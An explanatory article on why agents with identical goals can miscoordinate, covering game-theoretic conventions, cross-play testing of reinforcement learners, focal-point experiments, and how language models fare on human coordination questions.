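# Why people and AI systems with the same goal can still fail to coordinate

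## What it means to share a goal and still fail

Miscoordination happens when agents who want the same outcome fall short of the best result they could have reached together. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has long dealt with this problem. Philosophers studied it to explain how customs and languages can exist without anyone having agreed to them. AI researchers encounter it when they pair agents that different people built or trained.

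The usual example needs two drivers. They approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each has to keep left or keep right without knowing what the other will do. Both want only to get past safely. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Game Theory Week 1*, a set of university course slides, score a safe pass as 1 for each driver and a failed one as 0. ("Left" means each driver's own left, so two drivers who both keep left miss each other.)

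| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each driver tosses a coin to choose a side. Both go left a quarter of the time and both go right a quarter of the time, so the expected payoff is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, half of what they would get if they always chose the same side. One driver can't do better by thinking harder about the road, because left and right each have an expected payoff of 1/2 against someone who is equally likely to go either way.

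This is a common-interest game, in which every player receives the same payoff from each outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria. If each driver chooses a side by tossing a coin, that is an equilibrium too, because neither can do better by changing alone. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either driver would gain by switching sides. But if both switch, they are mismatched again, as when two people in a narrow corridor both step aside and still block each other.

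### Conventions

Real drivers rarely toss coins because they live in places with a convention. A convention is a regularity in behavior that solves a coordination problem because everyone expects it, though another would have worked as well. The philosopher David Lewis defined the idea in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. On Lewis's account, a regularity is a convention in a population when everyone follows it and expects everyone else to. They must have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and each must want everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be an alternative regularity that they would have been just as willing to follow if the others had been following it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows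 it, and so on.

Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause, and one objection matters for machines. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, although nobody in the society knows it could have been different. An AI agent that has only practised with partners who keep left is in much the same position. It can follow a convention perfectly without representing it as one of two options.

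*Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical note, separates games in which players must do the same thing, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, from games in which they must do different things, such as dancing, where one partner steps forward and the other steps back. If both step forward, they collide. The note also describes Lewis's signalling game, in which one player sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. The other player sees only the signal and must choose the action that fits the state. Either signal can stand for either state, and both players do equally well under either code, provided they use the same one.

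### The same goal, strictly

"Wanting the same thing" is ambiguous. Two people who both want a prize that only one of them can win want the same thing in one sense, but they are rivals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call such preferences merely symmetric. A shared goal in the strict sense requires identical preferences over outcomes, as when two teammates can only win the prize together.

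A dropped phone call shows how easily coordination problems and conflicts of interest get confused. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, both people want to resume the conversation, but each would rather the other paid for the call. If exactly one rings back, the caller gets 1 and the other person gets 2. If both ring or both wait, each gets 0. Both people face the same choices and payoffs, and they clearly have a coordination problem, but they also have a small conflict over who pays.

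Few human cases pass the strict test of having identical goals. Hammond and colleagues point out that even two players on the same sports team may each care who scores the winning point. A designer, however, can give two software agents exactly the same objective. The researchers think this is most likely to happen when one person or company assigns several agents to a single task, perhaps because parts of it must be done in different places at once, or because one agent might break down. Two self-driving cars from rival firms have goals that are similar enough for most purposes, because a collision would harm both far more than getting slightly ahead would benefit either.

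Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, which they measure by how far the agents fall short of the best possible outcome. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It covers any case where another outcome would have left someone better off and nobody worse off, so it includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when pricing programs that should compete keep prices high together. They consider miscoordination the simplest of the three and expect it to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

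Under the strict definition, two agents that share a goal have identical preferences. If they block each other's way, the reason cannot be greed or mistrust of the other's motives.

### An ambulance on a two-lane road

Hammond and colleagues built a small demonstration of how drivers who share a goal can follow different rules for reaching it. Cars on a two-lane road have to clear a path for an emergency vehicle coming from behind. Drivers in the United States pull over to the right, while the Indian rules used in the experiment require pulling over to the left.

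The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, by training one further on questions and answers about American driving rules and the other on questions and answers about Indian ones. GPT-4 wrote this material and people checked it. During a run, a version of GPT-4 that can process images described each simulated road scene in writing. The two fine-tuned models read the description and each chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or holding speed. A run counted as a failure if their actions conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

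The US-tuned and India-tuned models failed together in 31 of 40 simulations, or 77.5%. Untuned GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40.

Each tuned model had learned a sensible rule that works wherever everybody follows it, but the two rules conflict. The 77.5% figure is not an estimate of how often AI drivers would clash on a real road, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and the researchers deliberately made the two models differ on the point being tested. Hammond and colleagues also caution that the set-up has none of the complex sensors or continuous steering of a real car. They report no runs with two US-tuned models or two India-tuned ones, which would have shown how much of the failure came from the conflicting rules and how much, if any, came from fine-tuning making the models worse at the task in general. The conflicting rules are still by far the most likely cause, given that the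 models often disagreed about which side to yield to.

Much newer models have the same weakness, even when no one has tuned them to differ. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested agents in which a large language model chooses the actions or writes the program that chooses them. The agents played small games with one shared reward, and those built on models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro often settled on incompatible conventions.

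### Teams that see different things

The road game lasts one move, and the only thing hidden from a driver is the other driver's choice. Most teamwork lasts longer, and team members see different things. Researchers usually model such teamwork as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

At each step the world is in some state *s*. Each agent *i* receives a private observation *oⁱ*, rather than seeing *s* directly, and chooses an action *aⁱ*. The state and everyone's actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. They also determine a reward *R*, a single number that the whole team shares. Agent *i*'s policy *πⁱ* gives a probability for each possible next action, based on the history of what that agent has itself observed and done. The agents' policies together form a joint policy *π*. Its value *J(π)* is the total reward the team can expect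 from following it, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

In the ambulance case, the state would be the positions of all the vehicles, each car's observation would be what its own camera picks up, and the reward would depend on whether the ambulance got through. The left-or-right game is about the smallest possible example, with one state, one step and nothing to observe.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) notes that with a single agent, the model reduces to an ordinary problem of planning under uncertainty. For several agents, the paper poses the question theorists usually ask: does some joint policy earn at least a given total reward? Whoever answers it can choose every agent's policy together, and so never faces the drivers' difficulty. That difficulty does show in how Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues define an optimal policy in *Is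 Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), as any joint policy that reaches the highest value of *J*. On the road there are two such policies, "both left" and "both right", and if one driver follows the first while the other follows the second, they earn nothing.

### Testing agents with copies and with strangers

Researchers typically train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to earn more reward. A convenient way to supply a partner is self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Self-play has worked very well in chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In two-player games of this kind, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium strategies carry no such guarantee in common-interest games. An agent that keeps left does perfectly with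 a partner that also keeps left, but scores 0 with one that keeps right.

*Convention for One* is about people, but one of its examples fits self-play surprisingly well. Kate takes a pill at night and can't remember in the morning whether she has taken it, so she starts tipping the medicine bottle over after she takes the pill. This code works very well between earlier Kate and later Kate, but a visitor who found the bottle on its side would probably stand it up.

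To find out whether a trained agent relies on a private code of this sort, researchers use cross-play, testing it with partners it was not trained with. Take two joint policies, *π₁* and *π₂*, from separate training runs. Wolski and colleagues define their cross-play score as

XP(*π₁*, *π₂*) = ½ [ *J*(*π₁¹*, *π₂²*) + *J*(*π₂¹*, *π₁²*) ]

where the upper number marks the role and the lower number the training run. In other words, the first run's agent plays role 1 with the second run's agent in role 2, then they trade places, and the score is the average. If *π₁* is "both left" and *π₂* is "both right", each scores 1 in self-play and the pair scores 0 in cross-play.

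The easiest way to get unfamiliar partners is to run the same training program again with a different seed, the number that sets its random choices. Cross-play between agents from different runs is called inter-seed cross-play. Suppose eight runs of the road game produce four agents that happen to settle on left and four that settle on right. Each agent scores 1 with its own copy but matches only three of the other seven, so the average inter-seed score is 3/7, or about 0.43. Researchers treat the difference between the two averages, here 4/7, as a sign of how much agents depend on arbitrary habits from training.

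However, testing agents that share all their code could miss mismatches that would appear between agents built by separate teams of engineers. Wolski and colleagues checked this for one training method, Other-Play, in one cooperative game, Yokai. They varied the details of the program to produce 22 versions and kept the 11 whose agents played competently. Agents from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The same-code test therefore worked in this case, but Other-Play is designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, and whether the test works for other methods is an open question.

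Agents also don't always do worse in cross-play than in self-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from separate training runs did about as well with one another as with their own copies, across every pair of cities tested. Perhaps the road layout leaves the drivers little to work out among themselves, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

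Cross-play tests for zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate with an independently developed partner at the first meeting, without prior agreement on how to play the particular game. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) present this as a problem for designers. Several firms will build agents, such as self-driving cars, that must deal with each other in situations nobody can list beforehand. The firms need to agree on a general training method, but they are not allowed to agree on specific actions, such as choosing "left".

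Ad hoc teamwork is an older and looser problem, in which an agent joins unfamiliar teammates and adapts to them during the task. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduces it with the example of a cyclist badly hurt in a fall in a park abroad. Several strangers come running. They all want only to help, but they don't all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. To compare two candidate agents, Stone and colleagues propose taking a team that already works, removing one member at random, putting each candidate in the empty place in turn, and seeing which gets better results over many tasks.

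Researchers differ on how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) treats zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all rewards are identical. In the general case, teammates may also have private aims that do not conflict with the common task, and the newcomer cannot control how they behave. Hu and colleagues distinguish the two problems by timing and preparation. In zero-shot coordination, an agent has no time to learn about its partner, but the partner's designers have also prepared it to meet strangers. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may not have been prepared this way, and the newcomer has to learn how to work with it during the task. The difference in timing matters more for what follows, because an agent that can watch its partner for a while has evidence unavailable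 to the two drivers.

Partners who share a goal agree on how good each outcome is. Two drivers approaching each other, for example, both prefer passing safely to colliding, and neither has a reason to bluff or hold out for a better deal. But the goal doesn't determine which of several equally good solutions to follow, what a signal means, or who goes first. Something else has to settle these choices, and the question is what can do so when the partners have never met, or when one is a person and the other is an AI system with exactly the same goal.

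## Why a shared payoff does not choose between equilibria

Two people each pick one of *m* identical doors without talking, and they win a prize if they pick the same one. If either person picks uniformly at random, they match with probability 1/*m*, whatever the other does. With two doors the probability is 1/2, the same as for the drivers who toss coins, and with ten doors it is 1/10.

A shared bias would help them choose the same door. If both choose door *i* with probability *pᵢ*, they match with probability *p₁*² + *p₂*² + … + *pₘ*², which is smallest when all the doors are equally likely. With two doors, people who both lean 70–30 towards the first door match 58% of the time. If they lean opposite ways, they match 42% of the time. Both would like to lean the same way, but the prize is the same behind every door, so the payoffs give them no reason to favour one door over another.

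In a 1988 book, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to work out which equilibrium fully rational players would reach in any game. For *m* identical doors, their answer is that the players choose at random. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) points out that rational players would then match 1/*m* of the time, while real people do much better. People often match by using focal points, which are details that the payoffs leave out, such as the labels on the doors.

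### How a convention gets started

David Lewis's definition describes a convention that everyone already follows. Lewis also explained how conventions form, in an account summarized by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People first reach an equilibrium by chance, by agreement, or because something about it stands out. Once it has worked, it stands out a little more the next time, and after enough repetitions everyone expects it.

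The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that precedent alone gives nobody a reason to act. A driver who kept left yesterday should keep left again only if the other driver will, and the other driver has the same problem. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that conventions can arise without anyone having such a reason. In his models, strategies that earn more become more common in a population. For certain signalling games, almost every starting mix of strategies leads to a working code, and which code emerges depends on that mix.

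A random signal that both players can see also breaks a tie. Two drivers who watch the same coin toss can both go left on heads and right on tails, so they never mismatch. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and traffic lights are the everyday example. But both drivers must already take heads to mean left and tails to mean right. If one of them reverses the meanings, they mismatch every time.

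### Breaking a tie by playing again

In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) worked out how players with identical preferences should play a repeated coordination game. Their analysis includes players who have no common names for the options and so cannot use a rule like "take the first door".

With two options, each player tosses a coin every round until their choices match, and then both keep that choice. The chance that they are still unmatched halves each round, so on average they fail to match for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 round.

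Oddly, the players can do better with three options than with two, because a mismatch in the first round leaves exactly one option that neither picked. Each picks at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat the choice. If they don't, both switch to the remaining option, so if one picked red and the other green, both choose blue. They are certain to match from the second round on, and they lose only 2/3 of a round on average.

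Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that "stick with what worked" leaves players with another coordination problem. Suppose two players have just matched on left. They could both stay on left forever, or both alternate between left and right. Either plan wins every round, but if one player stays and the other alternates, they lose every second round. This objection does not apply to the three-option rule, because "switch to the other one" is ambiguous when there are two others, so alternating is no longer as good as staying. Goyal and Janssen find that the problem also arises with four options, and with six or more.

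A longer record of past moves doesn't solve the problem either, since any finite run of moves fits infinitely many rules. Goyal and Janssen describe a player whose partner always goes right, but who believes every round that the partner will probably switch to left. The player therefore always goes left, and the two never match, yet nothing that happens proves the belief wrong. Goyal and Janssen conclude that people can reason their way to a new convention only if they already share an older one, such as an idea of which patterns are worth continuing. That seems logically right to me, though people evidently share many such ideas.

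Simple learning programs can break a tie without any of this reasoning. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, paired two reinforcement learners in a game that paid 10 if both chose their first action or both chose their second, and 0 otherwise. The pairs soon coordinated, and over 100 trials they reached each equilibrium about half the time. Small chance events early in a trial determined which equilibrium a pair reached, so learners from different pairs would often mismatch if paired with each other.

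### When one match is better

The difficulty ought to disappear if one match is worth more than the other. In the Hi-Lo game, two players again share every payoff:

| | Partner chooses High | Partner chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses High** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player chooses Low** | 0 | 1 |

Almost everyone chooses High in experiments. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain why standard game theory still doesn't recommend it. Suppose a player thinks the partner will choose High with probability *p*. High then earns 2*p* on average and Low earns 1 − *p*, so High is better only if *p* is above 1/3. But *p* depends on what the partner expects the player to do, which depends on what the partner thinks the player expects, and so on. Each player has a reason to choose High only if the other has one. A player who is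 sure the partner will choose Low does best by choosing Low, so "both Low" is an equilibrium too.

*Team Reasoning* notes a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses High with probability 1/3 and Low with probability 2/3. Each then earns 2/3 on average, which is less than if both always chose Low.

Caring more about the partner's payoff does not help players choose between equilibria. Gold and Colman let each player put some weight on their own payoff and the rest on the partner's. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are always equal, so any weighted average of them is the same number, and the payoff table does not change.

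Assuming that the partner is equally likely to choose either option does not give a consistent reason to choose High. Under that assumption, High has an expected payoff of 1 and Low has an expected payoff of 1/2, so High is the better choice. But if this argument is sound, the partner can follow it too and will choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption.

Level-k reasoning keeps the 50–50 guess but drops the claim that players are perfectly rational. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, which is High, and each higher level gives the best reply to the level below it, which is also High. The prediction is correct, but it depends on how people imagine a level-0 player would choose. If they imagined one who picked Low more than two-thirds of the time, every higher level would choose Low.

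The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the pair, and does their part in it. In Hi-Lo, that combination is for both players to choose High, and a player can reach it without first predicting what the partner will do.

Level-k and team reasoning both predict High, so Hi-Lo can't show which one people use. Bardsley and Ule tested them with a different common-interest game. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount, and if they don't, each loses the larger of the two. Against a partner who picks at random, the best choices are 2 and 3, which lose 5.2 on average, while 10 loses 8. Level-k reasoning therefore predicts 2 or 3, and team reasoning predicts 10. The same people also played a version in which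 they knew a computer was choosing their partner's number at random. Bardsley and Ule found that team reasoning fitted the most common behavior and that replying to a random partner did not, although some choices fitted neither theory. In harder versions of the game, a few people seemed to choose as if their partner were picking at random.

Gold and Colman defend team reasoning, but their solution works only if both players know that both are reasoning as a team. A player who doubts this has to go back to asking whether *p* is above 1/3. Gold and Colman also think it is probably impossible to prove that a rational individual must identify with a group, so they look to morality for a reason instead. This is less of a problem for software engineers, who can program an agent to find the best joint outcome and do its part. The agent will still fail if its partner's engineers chose a different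 rule.

Team reasoning doesn't break ties either. For a team of two drivers, both keeping left is as good as both keeping right. Ties can even make a lower payoff the better target. Bardsley and Ule discuss a game with four options, three worth 10 and one worth 9, in which players win only if they choose the same option. Players choose the 9 most often. If they aim for a 10 but can't tell the 10s apart, they match a third of the time and average 3.33, whereas if they all choose the 9, they are sure to get 9. AI researchers use a version of this game with levers to test training methods.

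### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten distinguished two ways one equilibrium can be more attractive than another. A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. A risk-dominant equilibrium is safer for players who are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more on average against a partner who chooses by coin toss.

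These criteria can't conflict if the two players share every payoff. Suppose both players get *a* if they both choose X, a smaller amount *b* if they both choose Y, and *c*, which is less than either, if their choices differ. Against a partner who decides by coin toss, X earns (*a* + *c*)/2 on average and Y earns (*b* + *c*)/2. X is better because *a* is greater than *b*. However low *c* is, it doesn't affect the comparison, because a mismatch is equally likely with either action.

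The result also holds when the two mismatches have different values, *c* and *d*. Harsanyi and Selten's general test multiplies the losses each player would take by switching away from an equilibrium while the other stays. The product is (*a* − *c*)(*a* − *d*) for "both X" and (*b* − *c*)(*b* − *d*) for "both Y", and the first is always larger. Y may still be the better choice against a partner who chooses by coin toss, but for at most one player.

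The best-known example of a conflict between payoff and risk is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann, each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. If a hunter's partner is equally likely to choose either, hunting stag averages 4.5 and hunting hare averages 7.5, so the equilibrium with the higher payoff, where both hunt stag, is also the riskier one.

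This is not a common-interest game, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone bears the whole loss from the mismatch. If the hunters pooled their catch, a mismatch would give each of them 4. Against a partner who chose by coin toss, hunting stag would then earn 6.5 on average and hunting hare 5.5, so the conflict would disappear.

Harsanyi and Selten had assumed, as a stopgap, that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium if there is one. Aumann replied in 1990 that in the stag hunt, even an agreement to hunt stag might not hold. A hunter who secretly plans to hunt hare still wants the other to hunt stag, since the hare hunter then gets 8 rather than 7, so a promise to hunt stag is no evidence of the hunter's plans. Harsanyi accepted this and had abandoned the principle by 1995. The argument doesn't apply to Hi-Lo, because a player who plans to choose Low wants the partner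 to choose Low as well and has no motive to promise High.

### Groups that only nearly share a goal

The most famous experiments on coordination failure also involve a private cost. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published a study of the minimum-effort game, which resembles a production line that moves at the speed of its slowest worker. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and receives 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everyone chooses 7, everyone gets $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, everyone gets 70 cents. Someone who chooses 7 while another player chooses 1 gets only 10 cents. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it.

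In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. By the tenth round, most people were choosing 1. People who played in pairs and kept the same partner did far better, and most pairs reached 7.

The larger the group, the more confident a player must be in each of the others for 7 to be the better choice. Suppose each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, the partner must be more than 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, each of the 14 others must be more than 95% likely to. In *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, Crawford (1995) modelled how the spread in players' beliefs interacts with their learning over repeated rounds. In a large group, a wide spread almost guarantees that somebody starts low, which gives the others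 good reason to lower their own choices.

Van Huyck and colleagues also removed the charge for effort in some rounds. Everyone then received the same payment, which made it a true common-interest game, and nearly everyone chose 7. When they restored the charge, effort collapsed again. So the collapse is good evidence about people whose goals almost coincide, but it does not show that people with identical goals would settle for the worst equilibrium.

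Even with the charge in place, later experimenters found ways to keep effort high. Some let players send free messages about their intentions before they chose. The economist Roberto Weber started with pairs and added people slowly, letting the newcomers see how the group had played. Some of these groups kept effort high as they grew.

### How risk returns with a third action

With more than two actions, the safe choice and the best choice can come apart even when players share every payoff. Claus and Boutilier showed this with the climbing game:

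| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First agent plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

"Both A" and "both B" are equilibria, and "both A" is clearly better. But two agents that know nothing about the game begin by trying actions at random, and against a random partner the averages are:

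| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| **Partner** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents therefore drift towards C, for a payoff of 5. "Both C" is not an equilibrium, because the first agent can move to B and raise the payoff to 6. The partner then does better by moving to B as well, which raises the payoff to 7. They stop there, because if either agent tries A alone, both get −30. An agent would gain by moving to A only if its partner were already playing A at least about 47% of the time and B the rest.

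The agents fail to reach "both A" because C is a safe choice while they are still exploring, and from C they move to "both B". Harsanyi and Selten's test does not explain this failure, because "both A" is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant if C is left out.

In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, each agent kept a running estimate of what its actions earned, favored those with high estimates, and explored less over time. Claus and Boutilier proved that, under certain conditions on learning and exploration, such agents almost surely end up at an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. Agents that also observed their partner's actions and learned the value of every cell in the table did little better. They had learned that "both A" was worth 11, but they still chose the best reply to what their partner had usually done, which is the same trap as in Hi-Lo.

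Researchers call the underlying problem relative overgeneralization. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says it arises when a worse equilibrium has a higher average payoff against arbitrary partner actions. Testing for it is still standard. *QSIM* (2026) uses a version of the climbing game and notes that many algorithms still get stuck at a safer equilibrium.

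One remedy is to make the learner optimistic, so that it gives less weight to bad results that may have come from its partner's exploring. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), a training method reached the payoff of 11 with this change and stopped at a lower payoff without it.

But optimism doesn't help agents choose between equally good equilibria. Claus and Boutilier also used a penalty game, in which both agents receive 10 if they both choose their first action or both choose their third, 2 if they both choose their second, and a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third. Agents that judged each action by its highest possible payoff did badly, because the first and third actions looked equally good and nothing led both agents to the same one. When they also considered how often their partner had made the matching choice, they reached one of the best equilibria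 every time, but agents meeting for the first time have no such record.

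## What stands out to people and to language models

Strangers often manage to coordinate without a shared record to go on. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Any place would do as long as both went there, so the payoffs gave no reason to prefer one. According to the American Economic Association, many of Schelling's students chose to meet at noon under the clock at Grand Central Station.

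Schelling explained why in an interview, Steelman's *Thomas Schelling* (2005). He was teaching at Yale in the 1950s, when most male students in New England went to men's colleges and most female students went to women's colleges. Couples often met in New York, and all the trains went to Grand Central. Later students no longer dated that way, and when he asked them the same question, they "almost never" answered Grand Central.

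The question first occurred to Schelling while he was driving across the country with two college friends. One of them got out in San Antonio to buy peanut butter and crackers, and a police officer made Schelling move the car. By the time he got back through the one-way streets, the friend was gone. They eventually found each other, but realized they could be separated again in any city. All three spent the afternoon thinking separately about where they would go if that happened, and that evening they found that they had all chosen the main post office.

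They had reasoned in much the same way. The place had to be something that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could give directions to, and that public transport reached. That left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. They chose the post office because their mothers were sending letters to main post offices along the route. A stranger could have narrowed the choice to the same three places, but wouldn't have known about the letters.

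In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of this. They sort the options into classes so that everything within a class stands out equally to each player. If only one class has a single member, both players can aim for that member. If several classes have a single member, as with the three buildings, the players also have to agree on which one stands out most. If the town hall stands out far more to one player and the post office to the other, they have no focal point.

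### Picking, guessing and coordinating

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who could answer however they liked with people who were trying to match a partner they couldn't see. People in the second group gave the same answer much more often, so shared taste could not fully explain their agreement.

Mehta and colleagues distinguished several ways an answer can stand out. An answer has primary salience if it comes to mind or appeals to people. It has secondary salience if people choose it because they expect it to come to mind for others. It has Schelling salience if a rule such as "take the odd one out" picks it and the rule would work well if everyone followed it, even if nobody particularly likes the answer. Secondary salience corresponds to level-k reasoning and Schelling salience to team reasoning.

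Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two theories against each other in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They gave people lists of options with three instructions. Under "pick", people just chose an option. Under "guess", they tried to guess what someone else had chosen. Under "coordinate", they and a partner tried to choose the same option.

Researchers score the answers with the coordination index, which is the chance that two randomly drawn players chose the same option. One Nottingham question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Suppose ten people answer it. Six choose Saturday night, two choose Friday lunchtime, one chooses Monday morning, one chooses Wednesday evening and nobody chooses Sunday night. If *n* people answer and *nⱼ* of them choose option *j*, the index is

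CI = Σ *nⱼ*(*nⱼ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)] = (6×5 + 2×1 + 1×0 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 32/90 ≈ 0.36

Two of these people drawn at random have a 36% chance of agreeing. The formula is similar to the sum of squares for the identical doors, but it doesn't count anyone as matching themselves. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options, which gives 1.78 here. On this normalized scale, random choice averages 1, and complete agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

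In Amsterdam, people averaged 1.12 when picking, 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating. In Nottingham, the averages were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. People therefore agreed little more often than chance when they were only picking, and much more often when they had a reason to match.

Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in their Amsterdam experiment and support for cognitive hierarchy theory, the family that includes level-k reasoning, in their Nottingham experiment. If coordinating just means choosing what others would probably pick, guessers and coordinators should give similar answers, and in Nottingham their average scores were close. In Amsterdam the coordinators did far better on average than the guessers, which makes sense if they were looking for a rule that would work for both partners.

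Aharon and colleagues add some evidence for this reading. They had GPT-5.2 label the kinds of options people chose. In Amsterdam, pickers and guessers favored extremes, such as the largest or smallest item, while coordinators shifted towards the one option that lacked a property all the others had.

### When partners want slightly different things

Focal points are much weaker when the two players prefer different matches, even by a little. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine a game with a University of Chicago student in which each player chose between two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building. People coordinated often when both players would earn the same at either building. When each player would earn even slightly more at a different building, the buildings' names lost much of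 their effect.

A salient label is harder to rely on when each option pays one player slightly more than the other. If one player would earn slightly more at the Sears Tower and the other slightly more at the AT&T Building, each has to guess whether the partner will choose the famous name or the higher payoff, and what the partner expects them to choose. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes led more people to coordinate on the salient label when payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when they were asymmetric.

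Partners with strictly identical goals can't have this disagreement, because any bonus for meeting at the AT&T Building goes to both of them. They can still face a conflict between the label and the payoff. If the AT&T Building pays each of them a dollar more, one partner might go there for the dollar while the other goes to the Sears Tower because it is famous. Two machines that estimate a shared payoff separately could also get slightly different numbers, and then they might favor different buildings. But neither would have a reason to hold out for its own choice if it learned what the other would do.

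### Language models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, 14 from each city, to more than 20 language models and compared the answers with those of the original participants. They asked each question 90 times, 30 times with the options in each of three random orders. Their main analysis pools seven models whose parameters anyone can download, from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss families. All seven are well behind the best current systems. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro only as a supplement.

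Under "pick", the models agreed with one another more than people did. Their lead shrank under "guess" and "coordinate", where they still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

Nearly all the people who were trying to match chose Saturday night from a list of times, while the models split between two answers. Asked to choose among winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. People guessing a partner's choice from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 mostly chose 2000. Models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list, but probably few people would notice that.

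Aharon and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-oss-120B. On the Nottingham questions, it tended to choose central options, meaning those in the middle of some natural ordering, while people used a wider range of cues. Its choices were spread more evenly on the Amsterdam questions, which may be why the models did better there. GPT-5.2 again supplied the labels for this comparison, so what counts as central depends on a single language model.

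GPT-oss can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort, but the higher settings didn't clearly improve its scores and sometimes lowered them. The larger model often wrote an increasingly elaborate argument and then chose whichever option came first in the list. Models often justified this by saying that another language model would probably do the same. That rule is sensible when both partners see the same list, but Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options, so the first option differed between runs, and the models couldn't discover this by reasoning.

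Two changes to the prompt, the written instructions a model receives, had little effect on the pooled score in Nottingham. One recommended choosing an option unlike the others, and the other listed four ways an option can stand out and asked the model to use them. A third change told the model that it was from Nottingham, that its partner was a human from Nottingham, and that it should choose what a person from there would like to do or have. With this "culture" prompt, the models matched or beat the human scores in both cities. On the question about times of the week, they chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74.

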